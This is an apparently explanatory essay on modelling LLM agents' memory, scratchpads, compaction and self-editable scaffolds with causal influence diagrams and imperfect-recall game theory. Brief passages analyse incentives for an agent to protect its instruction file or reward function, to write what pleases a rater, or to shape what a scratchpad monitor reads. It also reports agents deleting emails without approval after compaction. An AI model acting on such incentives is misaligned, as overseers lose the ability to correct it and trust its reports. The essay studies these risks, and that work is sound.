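# Memory, Scratchpads and Editable Scaffolds in Causal Models of AI Agents' Incentives

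## How agents write to their own future inputs, and how incentive diagrams are read

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities that researchers use to find out what an agent gains by observing or influencing its environment. This analysis is harder for agents that run on language models, because many of them store notes, instructions, tools and code that their own later runs will read or execute. Such an agent can influence its own future input and, in some products, the program that assembles that input. To work out what the agent gains by doing so, an analyst first has to decide how to represent the stored material in the diagram.

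### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine which continuation follows which input. Developers usually freeze the weights before they release the model, so nothing it reads or writes in use changes the network. The content of the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once, varies from one call to the next. If a fact from yesterday's conversation is in neither the weights nor the context window, the model cannot use it today.

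A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the program that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its output. *Extensions*, part of the documentation for a small scaffold named Pi, describes the basic loop. In each turn, the scaffold sends one request to the model. If the reply contains tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or open a file, the scaffold executes them and may then start another turn that includes the results.

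Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, for help with a customer service ticket. Claude asks to list its memory directory, and the application returns the names of two files, one containing customer service guidelines and the other refund policies. Claude then asks for the guidelines, the application returns their text, and Claude uses them to draft its answer. Throughout, Claude only requests operations, which the application carries out on storage that the developer controls.

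A session is one run of the agent, from its initial context to its end. Only what the scaffold or the agent has stored carries over to the next session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context window, according to *How Claude remembers your project*. The scaffold then fills part of that window from disk. OpenClaw, an agent program accessible through messaging apps, copies a fixed set of files into the system prompt (the text that precedes the user's messages) on the first turn of a new session. It skips blank files and truncates long ones.

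Timing matters when tracing an effect. The scaffold of Nous Research's Hermes agent assembles this starting context once, when the session opens. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a fact the agent saves mid-conversation or an edit to an instruction file therefore does not reach the system prompt until the next session. In the meantime, the agent can still use the saved fact because the conversation is in its context window.

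### Five kinds of write

A write is any action whose result the system stores and the same agent later reads or executes. The earlier decision that produces the write is called the writer, and the later decision that uses it is called the reader. Agents in current products can write to at least five places.

A scratchpad is text that an agent writes while working on a task and reads again within that task. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that write code to reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. These agents save intermediate results to files so that they can track their progress and resume work. Hermes has a planning command with a similar use. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes an implementation plan and saves it to a file in the workspace before it executes anything.

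Anthropic's memory tool gives Claude persistent memory in the form of files that it can create, edit, rename and delete, and that later sessions read. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context window might reset at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic's documentation suggests that the first session set up a progress log and a list of features, and that each later session read both at the start and update the log before it ends. Claude Code has its own version of memory, which is on by default. Claude saves what it thinks would be useful in a future conversation, and each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever is less.

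An instruction file also persists, but the scaffold loads it into every session, and it contains instructions on how the agent should behave or what it should aim for. OpenClaw calls its file SOUL.md and treats it as the high-priority layer for tone, opinions and boundaries. In many products only people write such files. Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, holds instructions from the user, and Claude adds to it when the user asks. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* goes further, with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

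Agents also write tools. Hermes keeps "skills", which are folders of written procedures and sometimes helper scripts that the agent can run. Nous Research reports that the agent creates, patches and deletes its own skills, by default without the user's approval. Some of these changes come from a review that runs in the background after a turn ends. Users can turn on a setting that holds each change until they accept it. Anthropic describes a simpler version, in which an agent saves working code as a function for future use.

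Scaffold code is the program that runs the agent. Pi's *There are many agent harnesses but this one is yours* invites users to have Pi modify itself in place, reload, and keep going. These modifications are extensions, modules that run inside the Pi process with the same permissions as Pi itself. An extension can filter the message history before the model receives it, rewrite the system prompt, block a tool call, or replace a tool's result. Writing an extension can therefore change how every later input reaches the model, including inputs unrelated to the extension's text.

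These names classify writes by where the material is stored and when the agent reads it again. They are a poor guide to how the material affects the agent. If a user asks Claude Code to remember "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install software packages), it stores the sentence in persistent memory, even though the sentence is an instruction. A Hermes skill is part instruction and part program. A progress file that starts as a scratchpad becomes persistent memory if a later session opens it.

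An instruction file doesn't compel an agent to comply either. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and its own notes as context and may not follow them strictly, whereas the client program enforces permission settings whatever Claude decides. In a causal model, the file and notes are variables that the agent takes into account, while the permission settings are variables that limit what it can do.

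### Nodes, arrows and policies

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn them to another use: they draw the situation of a machine-learning system that developers train towards some objective, and ask how an optimal system would behave there. Their causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its arrows have a direction and no route along them leads back to its start. It has three types of node:

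- A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes.
- A chance node stands for anything else in the situation that can take different values. (Everitt and colleagues call these structure nodes.)
- A utility node stands for something the agent is trying to make as large as possible. No arrows leave it.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents a direct causal effect. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For a chance or utility node, it means there is no direct effect, and for a decision node, it means the agent does not directly observe that fact.

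Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an introduction for a wider audience, use the example of a Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water the lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and how green the grass is. The sprinkler also affects the greenness, which is the utility. Jones sees the forecast and whether the newspaper has come, so both have information links into the sprinkler decision. Only the forecast is useful, because it is evidence about the weather. The value of an observation is the best expected utility Jones can reach with its link in place minus the best he can reach without it. For the newspaper, this is zero. An information link therefore shows what is available to a decision, but an optimal agent may have no use for it.

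Everitt and colleagues add numbers to the graph by giving each chance and utility node a function that sets its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term for whatever the model leaves out. They also specify a probability distribution over the random terms. The decision node has no such function. Instead, the agent supplies a decision rule, which maps what it knows at the decision to the probabilities of each action. A policy is the set of an agent's decision rules, so in a diagram with one decision it consists of a single rule. Adding a policy to the model gives every outcome a probability and determines the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

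### The instrumental control incentive

Information can pass along an arrow in either direction. If an arrow runs from rain to wet ground, each is evidence of the other. Influence passes only forward, so hosing down the ground does not bring rain. Readers can therefore see what an agent might want to influence by following the arrows forward.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Jones would gain from controlling the weather but has no such incentive on it, because nothing Jones does with the sprinkler affects the weather. The incentive is called "instrumental" because controlling the variable is a means to utility.

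The formal definition rests on a hypothetical. Take a variable X and suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now let X take the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some action d, while the agent's actual choice goes on affecting everything else as before. Write U(X_d) for the utility that results, U for the ordinary utility, and o for what the agent observes before it decides. The incentive exists, given o, if under every optimal policy

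E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some action d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues put the same idea in terms of two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

An instrumental control incentive can be present in one context and absent in another, even though the graph is the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a green lawn gives Jones a utility of 1, that watering reduces utility by 0.2, and that the lawn is green exactly when the soil is moist, which happens if it rains or the sprinkler runs. The forecast is never wrong. When it predicts sun, the best choice is to water, for a utility of 0.8. The test for an incentive on soil moisture keeps the 0.2 loss from watering but gives the soil the moisture it would have had without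 the sprinkler. The lawn then turns brown and utility drops to −0.2, so there is an instrumental control incentive on soil moisture. When the forecast predicts rain, the best choice is to leave the sprinkler off, for a utility of 1. Giving the soil the moisture that watering would have produced changes nothing, because the rain makes it moist anyway, so there is no incentive in that context.

For a diagram with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove a test that needs only the graph. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

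decision → … → X → … → utility

The variable may also be the utility itself, at the end of the path. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities consistent with the graph produces that incentive.

If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing it with the value it would have had under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations above are equal whatever numbers the model uses, so the incentive cannot exist. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct functions that produce the incentive in any graph with a path from the decision through X to a utility node.

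If the graph is right and contains no path, an analyst can rule out the incentive without knowing any probabilities. Finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the numbers may still be such that it doesn't arise, as in the rain forecast example.

The test can also guide a redesign. In another of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts and receives utility from the user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the graph admits an incentive to influence opinions. The system might provoke strong emotions because an emotional user is easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Opinions then have no path to utility, so the incentive disappears. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click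 given their original opinions. If its predictions reflected the effect of earlier posts on those opinions, the incentive would return.

An agent can change a variable without having an incentive to do so. Every optimal policy might alter X in the same way as a side effect, even though X doesn't affect utility. The definition of an incentive is designed to exclude such cases. Similarly, when an agent keeps notes, a note that a session writes for one purpose may also change how later sessions behave in ways that don't increase that session's utility.

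The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is or which of two incentives would prevail. The analyst must know the causal relations in advance, though for an artificial agent many of them follow from its design and objective. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relations that change over time are difficult to express in causal diagrams, which is a problem when modelling an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold. An incentive describes what optimal policies would gain in a given situation, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained model acts on it.

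The path test also covers only a single decision, and an agent with stored notes makes at least two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention two ways to extend the analysis. The first is to fix the policy for every decision but one, which is unrealistic when the other decisions would adapt. The second is to treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but then one can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The mechanised graph, a more detailed tool, adds nodes for the decision rules themselves.

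### The two-module example

A small example with two decisions illustrates most of the difficulties. A machine has two modules, and exactly one is faulty, module A with probability 0.4 or module B with probability 0.6. An agent works on the machine in two sessions.

In session 1, the agent learns which module is faulty and writes a note, choosing the wording itself. In session 2, it starts with a fresh context window and repairs one module, with the note as its only information about the fault. Utility is 1 if the agent repairs the faulty module and 0 if it repairs the other. In the basic version of the example, the agent has this utility function in both sessions, and writing the note does not reduce its utility.

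Four letters will serve for the parts of the example:

| Symbol | Type of node | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F | chance | the faulty module, A or B |
| W | decision | what the agent writes in session 1, knowing F |
| R | decision | which module the agent repairs in session 2, knowing only the note |
| U | utility | 1 if R matches F, otherwise 0 |

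## Where memory goes in the diagram

The symbols F, W, R and U leave out the note itself. Between the writing in session 1 and the repair in session 2, the text sits in storage, where a scaffold may truncate it or a user may edit it. The stored note therefore needs a chance node of its own, M. The diagram then has five arrows:

- F → W is an information link. The agent knows which module is faulty when it writes.
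- W → M is a causal effect. What the agent writes affects what is in storage later.
- M → R is an information link. The agent reads the stored note before it repairs anything.
- R → U and F → U are causal effects. The repair and the fault together determine utility.

There is no arrow from F to R because the agent in session 2 does not see the fault, and none from W to R because it does not remember writing. Writing carries no penalty, so there is no arrow from W to U.

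Without the link from M to R, the agent's best policy is always to repair module B, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. With the link and a note that names the faulty module, its expected utility is 1, so the value of observing the note is 0.4. Now suppose that storage loses the note one time in ten and session 2 finds an empty file. The agent repairs B in those cases, so its overall expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The analyst records this loss in the function attached to M. If a user can edit the file, the analyst would add another arrow into M.

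### Dated versions of the memory

Suppose session 2 also updates the note after the repair. With a single node for the note, there would be an arrow from M to R and another from R back to M. That is a loop, which a causal influence diagram does not allow. The remedy is a separate node for each version. M1 is the content of the memory after session 1, M2 the content after session 2, and so on. For a decision D2 in session 2, the arrows are:

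M1 → D2 → M2, and M1 → M2

The second arrow into M2 is there because whatever session 2 leaves alone stays in the file.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use dated nodes for a similar problem. Their agent learns to maximise a numerical reward computed by a program that it can alter. Each time step has its own version of this reward function, which depends on the previous version, the agent's last action, the state of the environment and what the user intends. They point out that an agent cannot influence the version in force when it acts, because that version came first. The same is true of notes. Session 2 can have an instrumental control incentive on M2 but not on M1, however much a better M1 might have helped it, because no path leads from its decision to M1.

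A decision's date also determines what the agent can observe when making it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) rule out links from a decision's effects back into that decision, because they would create a cycle. So when an agent saves a file and then opens it to check the result, it makes two decisions, and the check has the later date.

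The number of memory nodes to draw depends on when the memory is read. One node per session is enough if the agent reads memory only at the start of a session and writes to it only at the end. A diagram of Hermes needs two nodes mid-session, one for the file on disk and one for the older copy in its system prompt.

### Fixing the later decision rules

To apply the one-decision path test to W, the analyst gives R a decision rule and treats R as a chance node, so that the reader's behaviour becomes part of the writer's environment.

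Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, describe a systematic way to do this. They start with the last decision, find its best rule, and convert the decision into a chance node that follows this rule. They then repeat these steps for the decision before it, until none remain.

The procedure needs a last decision whose best rule is the same whatever rules the earlier decisions follow. Diagrams that meet this condition at every stage are called soluble. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, state the condition as a test on the graph. They add a node for each decision rule and take as known the later decision's action and everything it observes. If the earlier rules could still be informative about the utility that the later decision affects, that order of decisions fails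 the test.

An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and decisions always passes. Nilsson and Lauritzen's example of an agent that forgets is a pig breeder who keeps no records of individual pigs. Each month a vet tests a pig for a disease, and the breeder decides whether to treat it based only on that month's result. The test is unreliable, so the best response to a positive result in the third month depends on how likely the pig is to be ill by then, which depends on the rule for treating it in the first two months.

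The two-module example fails as well. Session 2 finds the letter A in a file. The letter could mean that A is faulty or that A is fine, and only session 1's rule for choosing words settles which. Working backwards cannot start, so the analyst has to assume a rule for the reader, and the answer depends on the assumption:

| Rule assumed for session 2 | Best note in session 1 | Expected utility | Incentive on M? |
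|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the module that the note names | Name the faulty module | 1 | Yes |
| Repair the module that the note does not name | Name the working module | 1 | Yes |
| Always repair B | Any note | 0.6 | No |

The third rule is optimal if session 1 writes the same thing whatever the fault, though it looks foolish. For language models, the first rule is the natural assumption because both sessions use ordinary English. They usually also share the same weights, which links the two sessions' rules, but this method ignores that link. Anyone who claims that an agent has an incentive to write should still state the reader's rule on which the claim depends.

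### Three drawings of one system

The agent can set M itself, so M need not be a chance node outside the agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling study an agent that can set and clear a few bits and receives them back as part of its next input. In one of their tasks, a cart must pick up a load at one end of a track and drop it at the other, but cannot observe whether it is loaded. The cart sets a single bit when it unloads and clears it when it loads, so a learner with no memory of its own can drive correctly by reading the bit.

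One can draw the boundary of this agent around the learner alone, or around the learner and its bits. The two-module example offers the same choice, and a third drawing treats the entire run as one decision, written here as Π:

| Drawing | Arrows | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the environment | F → W → M → R → U; F → U | W and R |
| Memory inside the agent | F → R → U; F → U | R |
| Whole run as one decision | Π → W → M → R → U; Π → R; F → W; F → U | Π |

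The first drawing, built above, has a node for the note, so the analyst can test for an incentive on the note and add whatever else affects it. It also helps to separate two reasons for influencing a variable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate these with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness, using the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would gain from more physical activity because it affects fitness directly, and from better tracker firmware only because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendation.

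A note resembles the firmware as long as every path from M to U runs through R. In such a graph, according to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the agent's only reason to influence M is to make it more informative about something else, here the fault. If a user also read the notes and rated the agent on them, a path from M to U would bypass R, and the agent could gain by writing what pleased the user.

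The second drawing gives the agent perfect recall, which Nilsson and Lauritzen represent by adding an arrow to each decision from every earlier decision and from everything known at that earlier decision. Once there is an arrow from F to R, the note adds nothing and the analyst can drop both W and M. This drawing is simpler, and it suits questions about the outside world, such as whether an agent with good notes would gain by influencing a customer. But it can't represent a lost, edited or false note, and it has no variable for testing whether the agent has an incentive to write. It also treats every write as a change to the agent itself, which leaves open whether that change counts as self-modification.

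In the third drawing, the only decision is which policy to use for both sessions, and W and R then carry it out. Everitt and colleagues mention choosing a policy as one of the settings their one-decision results cover. The problem of what the letter A means disappears, because whoever chooses the policy chooses the writer's rule and the reader's rule together. With two possible notes and no randomising, each session has four possible rules, which makes 16 policies. Two of these have an expected utility of 1, one for each way of assigning meanings to the letters. Whoever chooses the policy is in a position close to that of a developer who trains the agent on complete runs.

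In the third drawing one cannot tell which session has the incentive, since there is a path from Π through M to U although session 2 cannot influence the note it receives. The drawing also assumes that session 1 controls what session 2 will do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show how much this can matter, using an agent whose reward function may change while it works. If the agent plans as though it will choose all later actions under its present reward function, no path leads from the next version of that function to its utility, and it has no incentive to protect the present one. If it expects its later actions to follow whichever version is then in force, there is such a path:

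action 1 → next reward function → action 2 → later reward

In the second case, the agent can gain by preserving the reward function. The diagram for this case has a separate agent for each time step. If an instruction file takes the place of the reward function, an analyst who draws a long run as one decision could overlook an incentive to protect the file.

The first drawing is therefore the safest place to start for most questions about writes. The other two are simplifications to use once the memory is known to be reliable or it no longer matters which session gains.

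### Retrieval and summaries

A memory with thousands of entries will not fit in the context window, so a search program usually selects a few. The reader then sees only this selection, C. The link from M to R becomes M → C → R, and the query that triggered the search also has an arrow into C.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) intervenes on which memory entries the model receives. The value of a set S of entries is the expected score, between 0 and 1, of the model's answer when its memory is exactly S. The ideal selection is the set of at most k entries with the highest value. Computing this is infeasible in practice, since a memory of only 100 entries has more than 79 million subsets of five or fewer. The proposed method instead uses a small number of these interventions to estimate how much individual entries contribute. The common practice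 is to pick the entries most similar to the query, but a similar entry may leave the answer unchanged or make it worse.

The extra node changes the writer's incentives. Suppose the search finds the note about the faulty module 70% of the time, and session 2 repairs B when the search fails. Expected utility is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If adding the machine's serial number to the note raised the chance of finding it to 95%, expected utility would rise to 0.98, although the note would contain no more information about the fault. The writer now has an incentive on C as well as on M. When the agent decides which files to open, as Claude does with Anthropic's memory tool, C depends on another decision, and an information link runs from the file names to that decision.

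Summaries raise a similar problem within a session. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents compaction as a function that takes the history H and returns a summary, which is used in place of H for every later response. In the diagram, H → later decision becomes H → summary → later decision.

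Whether the summary is a chance node or a decision depends on what produces it. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which a second process monitors the agent's token count, pauses the agent, has another model call summarise the context, and replaces the context with the summary. When Waites later asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no and explained the summary as a briefing from the system. Once the scaffold supplied a count of compactions with each message, the agent answered correctly. This summary is a chance node because the agent neither chose it nor observed the process that made it, and the count adds an information link.

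*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding scaffolds instead prompt the same model to summarise its own work. It also reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, includes these summaries in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model. If later reward shapes how a model summarises, the analyst should draw the summary as a decision node. If the model only follows a fixed summarising prompt, a chance node is a reasonable approximation.

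The summary should have its own node in either case, because it can change behaviour by itself. Wang and colleagues had an agent suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, with the same summaries, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for much of the effect but not all. In one session the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

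Files and summaries need separate nodes in the diagram because they reach later decisions by different paths. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. For two models with million-token context windows, scores barely changed whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on the program-building tasks, the first summary left out about one of the three rules against cheating, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. The agents could reread their code on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

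An additional path may also go unused. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each compaction and put its location in the summary. No model did measurably better, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a test of reproducing research papers.

### The scratchpad as one decision or many

A language model that reasons in writing reads each step back before it produces the next. An analyst could draw one decision for every step or a single decision for all the reasoning. Van Merwijk and colleagues give conditions for merging decisions without losing any positive value of information. The decisions must have links between them, and each must have the same information links from outside. Uninterrupted reasoning meets these conditions because every step has access to the same prompt and to the steps before it.

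A tool call breaks the condition. If step 1 runs a test and step 2 reads the result, a merged decision would have one arrow to the result and another back from it. Compaction between two steps breaks it too, because the second step no longer has all the information the first had. Merging also loses information when the text affects someone else's decisions. If a monitor reads the scratchpad and can stop the task, the agent may gain by influencing what the monitor reads, and the analyst needs a node for the text to detect that incentive.

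Even where merging is allowed, a modeller may want to know whether the written steps affect the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments that altered the reasoning text and measured which action the model then ranked first. In 201 cases, the altered text introduced a runner-up action that the model had not gone on to choose. The model switched to the runner-up every time when it gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. The text is therefore a cause of the action, but a weaker one once the model has nearly settled. Merging the late steps with the action loses less than merging the early ones.

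Removing older reasoning affects some models more than others. When Salle and colleagues removed the reasoning from earlier turns before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop.

Neither drawing shows why a model benefits from a scratchpad. An optimal agent in a causal influence diagram can use any rule that maps what it knows to an action, however much calculation the rule takes. It could choose the best answer directly from the prompt, so intermediate notes would not help it. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per step, so writing notes helps it. To represent that benefit, the analyst has to restrict the rules available to the final step.

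A related choice is whether writing to memory is a separate action. Peshkin and colleagues compare two designs. In one, changing a memory bit takes a turn, and the agent does nothing else that turn. In the other, every ordinary action also sets the memory, so each bit doubles the number of possible actions. A call to a memory tool is like the first design, and the diagram shows it as a separate decision that may carry a penalty. Scratchpad text written alongside a tool call is like the second, and the diagram shows the two as a single decision with arrows to both the memory and the world.

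### Artifacts as memory

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) starts from agents' limited capacity and gives a formal account of how objects in the environment can serve as an agent's memory. It defines an artifact as an observation o that guarantees the agent previously observed some different o′. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. If she later sees a folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

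They prove that artifacts make part of a history redundant. Take a history H with more than one observation and at least one artifact. Then there is a history H′ with one observation fewer such that

I(O_next; H) = I(O_next; H′)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and O_next is the next observation. To obtain H′, delete the observation that the artifact guarantees. Anyone who has the artifact can infer what is missing, so the deletion loses no information.

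One way to test whether an agent uses its environment as memory is to compare learners of different sizes. An agent has moved some of its memory into the environment if, with artifacts present, it performs at least as well as a larger agent of the same design does without them. The difference in size between the two agents is an upper limit on how much memory the smaller one has moved.

In the experiments, an agent had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells and could see only the cells around it. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action collected a total reward of about 6,470 when it could see the path, while a learner with 64 weights collected about 1,920 without it. A random path, a misleading path and a set of landmarks also helped some learners.

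These results are weaker evidence about memory than they first appear. A painted shortest path doesn't record anything the agent did, and it gives the agent the route. The closest parallel to an agent's own notes is another experiment, in which the agent left a trail that gradually faded. With 256 weights and a trail, the agent collected about 7,600, more than the 6,430 collected by a 400-weight agent without a trail. But the 400-weight agent was easy to beat, since it happened to do worse than a 256-weight agent without a trail, which collected 6,840. The largest agent, with 576 weights and no trail, collected about 7,780.

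The definition is also too strict for most stored notes to satisfy. A note naming module A counts as an artifact of seeing that A was faulty only if session 1 never writes that note without seeing the fault and nobody else can edit the file. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires complete certainty, and they leave artifacts that carry partial information to later work.

The trail has the same place in a diagram as the note: movement → trail → later observation → later movement → reward. By the path test, an agent can therefore have an incentive to influence the trail. The agents received no reward for leaving a trail, and Martin and colleagues describe the resulting memory as unintentional. They did not test whether an agent would go out of its way to leave a more useful trail, which would distinguish an agent acting on that incentive from one that benefits from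 a side effect of walking.

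## One policy across sessions that do not remember each other

In the two-module example, session 2 runs on the same weights as session 1 and would respond to the same text in much the same way, but it does not remember what session 1 saw or did. Game theorists have studied agents like this since the 1950s, and their results show how much a note can be worth and when forgetting is an advantage.

### Perfect recall

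An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows everything it knew and chose at its earlier decisions. The agent in the two-module example lacks perfect recall because the repair decision R has no link from F or W. Restarting with an empty context removes all such links. Within a session, a language model comes close to perfect recall until its context is compacted, since the context window still contains what it read and wrote.

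### Forgetful or absent-minded

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has lost an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier choice, while an absent-minded agent cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. An ordinary influence diagram may look the same in both cases because it shows only that links are missing. The difference appears only in the mechanised graph.

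A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever governs each variable, with an arrow from that node to the variable. For a chance or utility node, the added node is its function or probability distribution. For a decision, it is the decision rule, written here as ρ. Arrows between the added nodes show what the best choice of a rule depends on. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, call one decision strategically relevant to another if changing only the first decision's rule can make an optimal rule for the second no longer optimal.

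In the two-module example, the decision rules have these arrows:

ρW → W, ρR → R, ρW → ρR, ρR → ρW

Each session's best rule depends on the other's, so the two rules form a loop, which prevents an analyst from working backwards from the last decision. Mechanised graphs allow loops among rules, though not among ordinary variables.

The agent in this example is forgetful, and each of its decisions has its own rule. An absent-minded agent has a single rule that feeds several decisions:

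ρ → D1, ρ → D2

Each arrow represents a separate draw from the same distribution. If the rule is to continue with probability 2/3, the agent may continue at D1 and stop at D2.

It is not obvious which graph describes two sessions on the same weights, but giving each session its own decision rule is a reasonable approximation. Although every session uses the same function from contexts to outputs, that function can respond differently to different inputs. In the two-module example, session 1 sees a fault report and session 2 sees a note, so the model can behave one way as a writer and another as a reader. Taken literally, Fox and colleagues' definition would still make every language-model agent absent-minded, because all of its sessions share one function.

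Suppose that a scheduler starts an agent every night with the same prompt, asking it to send a customer one reminder, and the scaffold keeps no log. The agent cannot tell whether an earlier run has already sent the reminder, so it is as likely to send it on the second night as on the first. This agent is fully absent-minded, and the diagram needs one rule shared by all the sessions. Whether a shared rule is needed depends on whether two sessions can face the same context.

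Even when contexts differ, treating the model as having a separate rule for each one is an approximation, because training that changes its response to one context usually affects its response to similar ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives AIs instantiated from the same base model as an example of agents whose policies share functional parts. The behaviour of one such agent is therefore evidence about what another will do.

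### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A highway has two exits that look alike, and a driver who reaches either one cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Her payoff is 0 if she leaves at the first exit, 4 if she leaves at the second, and 1 if she never leaves.

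Let p be the probability that she continues when she reaches a junction. She takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so her expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Her expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If she has one bit of storage, which she sets as she passes the first junction, she can continue when the bit is unset and exit when it is set, so she always earns 4.

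| What the driver can do | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the same action at both junctions | Continue | 1 |
| Choose at random separately at each junction | Continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Read a note that she has passed the first junction | Continue, then exit | 4 |

Writing the note therefore raises her expected payoff by 4 − 4/3 = 8/3. An unreliable note raises it by less. If the note disappears before the second junction with probability k, and the driver exits whenever she finds it, her expected payoff is 4p − 3kp², where p is now the probability that she continues when she finds no note. With k = 0.1, she should always continue when she finds no note, which gives an expected payoff of 3.7. She should go back to choosing at random only if the note disappears more than two-thirds of the time.

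In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the benefit of memory by dividing the agent's payoff with perfect recall by its payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. They prove that recall never lowers the optimal payoff of an agent acting alone, since the agent can ignore what it remembers.

They also find that recall adds nothing to an agent's optimal payoff if the agent acts alone, is not absent-minded and faces no chance events. Such an agent can fix its whole plan in advance, and a later session can work out from the plan what the earlier ones did. Notes are valuable when an earlier session learned something that the agent could not have known when it made the plan, or when the agent cannot tell how far through the plan it is.

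In the two-module example, which has a chance event but no absent-mindedness, remembering the fault raises expected utility from 0.6 to 1, a ratio of about 1.67. With absent-mindedness, the ratio can be far larger. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, an agent must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, and any mistake ends the game with no payoff. If the agent's memory resets after every round, its best policy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For ten rounds, that is less than one in a thousand. An agent that can count rounds always succeeds.

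### Why random choice can help

The absent-minded driver does better by choosing at random than by following any deterministic policy, but a forgetful agent that is not absent-minded gains nothing from randomising. Fox and colleagues prove that, for any randomised policy such an agent might use, some deterministic policy does at least as well if everyone else behaves the same way. With the rest of the policy held fixed, expected utility is a linear function of each action probability, so the agent loses nothing by moving all the probability to the best action. The driver's expected payoff is a curve instead, because the same probability p applies at both junctions, and it can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

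The driver must also make a separate random choice at each junction. If she tosses a coin before setting out and sticks to the result, she takes the same action at both junctions and earns at most 1. In Fox and colleagues' terms, a mixed policy randomises once at the outset, and a behavioural policy randomises at each decision. A language model that samples its output follows a behavioural policy. If its developer makes it always produce the most likely output, two sessions with identical contexts will take the same action, so in the driver's position they would earn at most 1.

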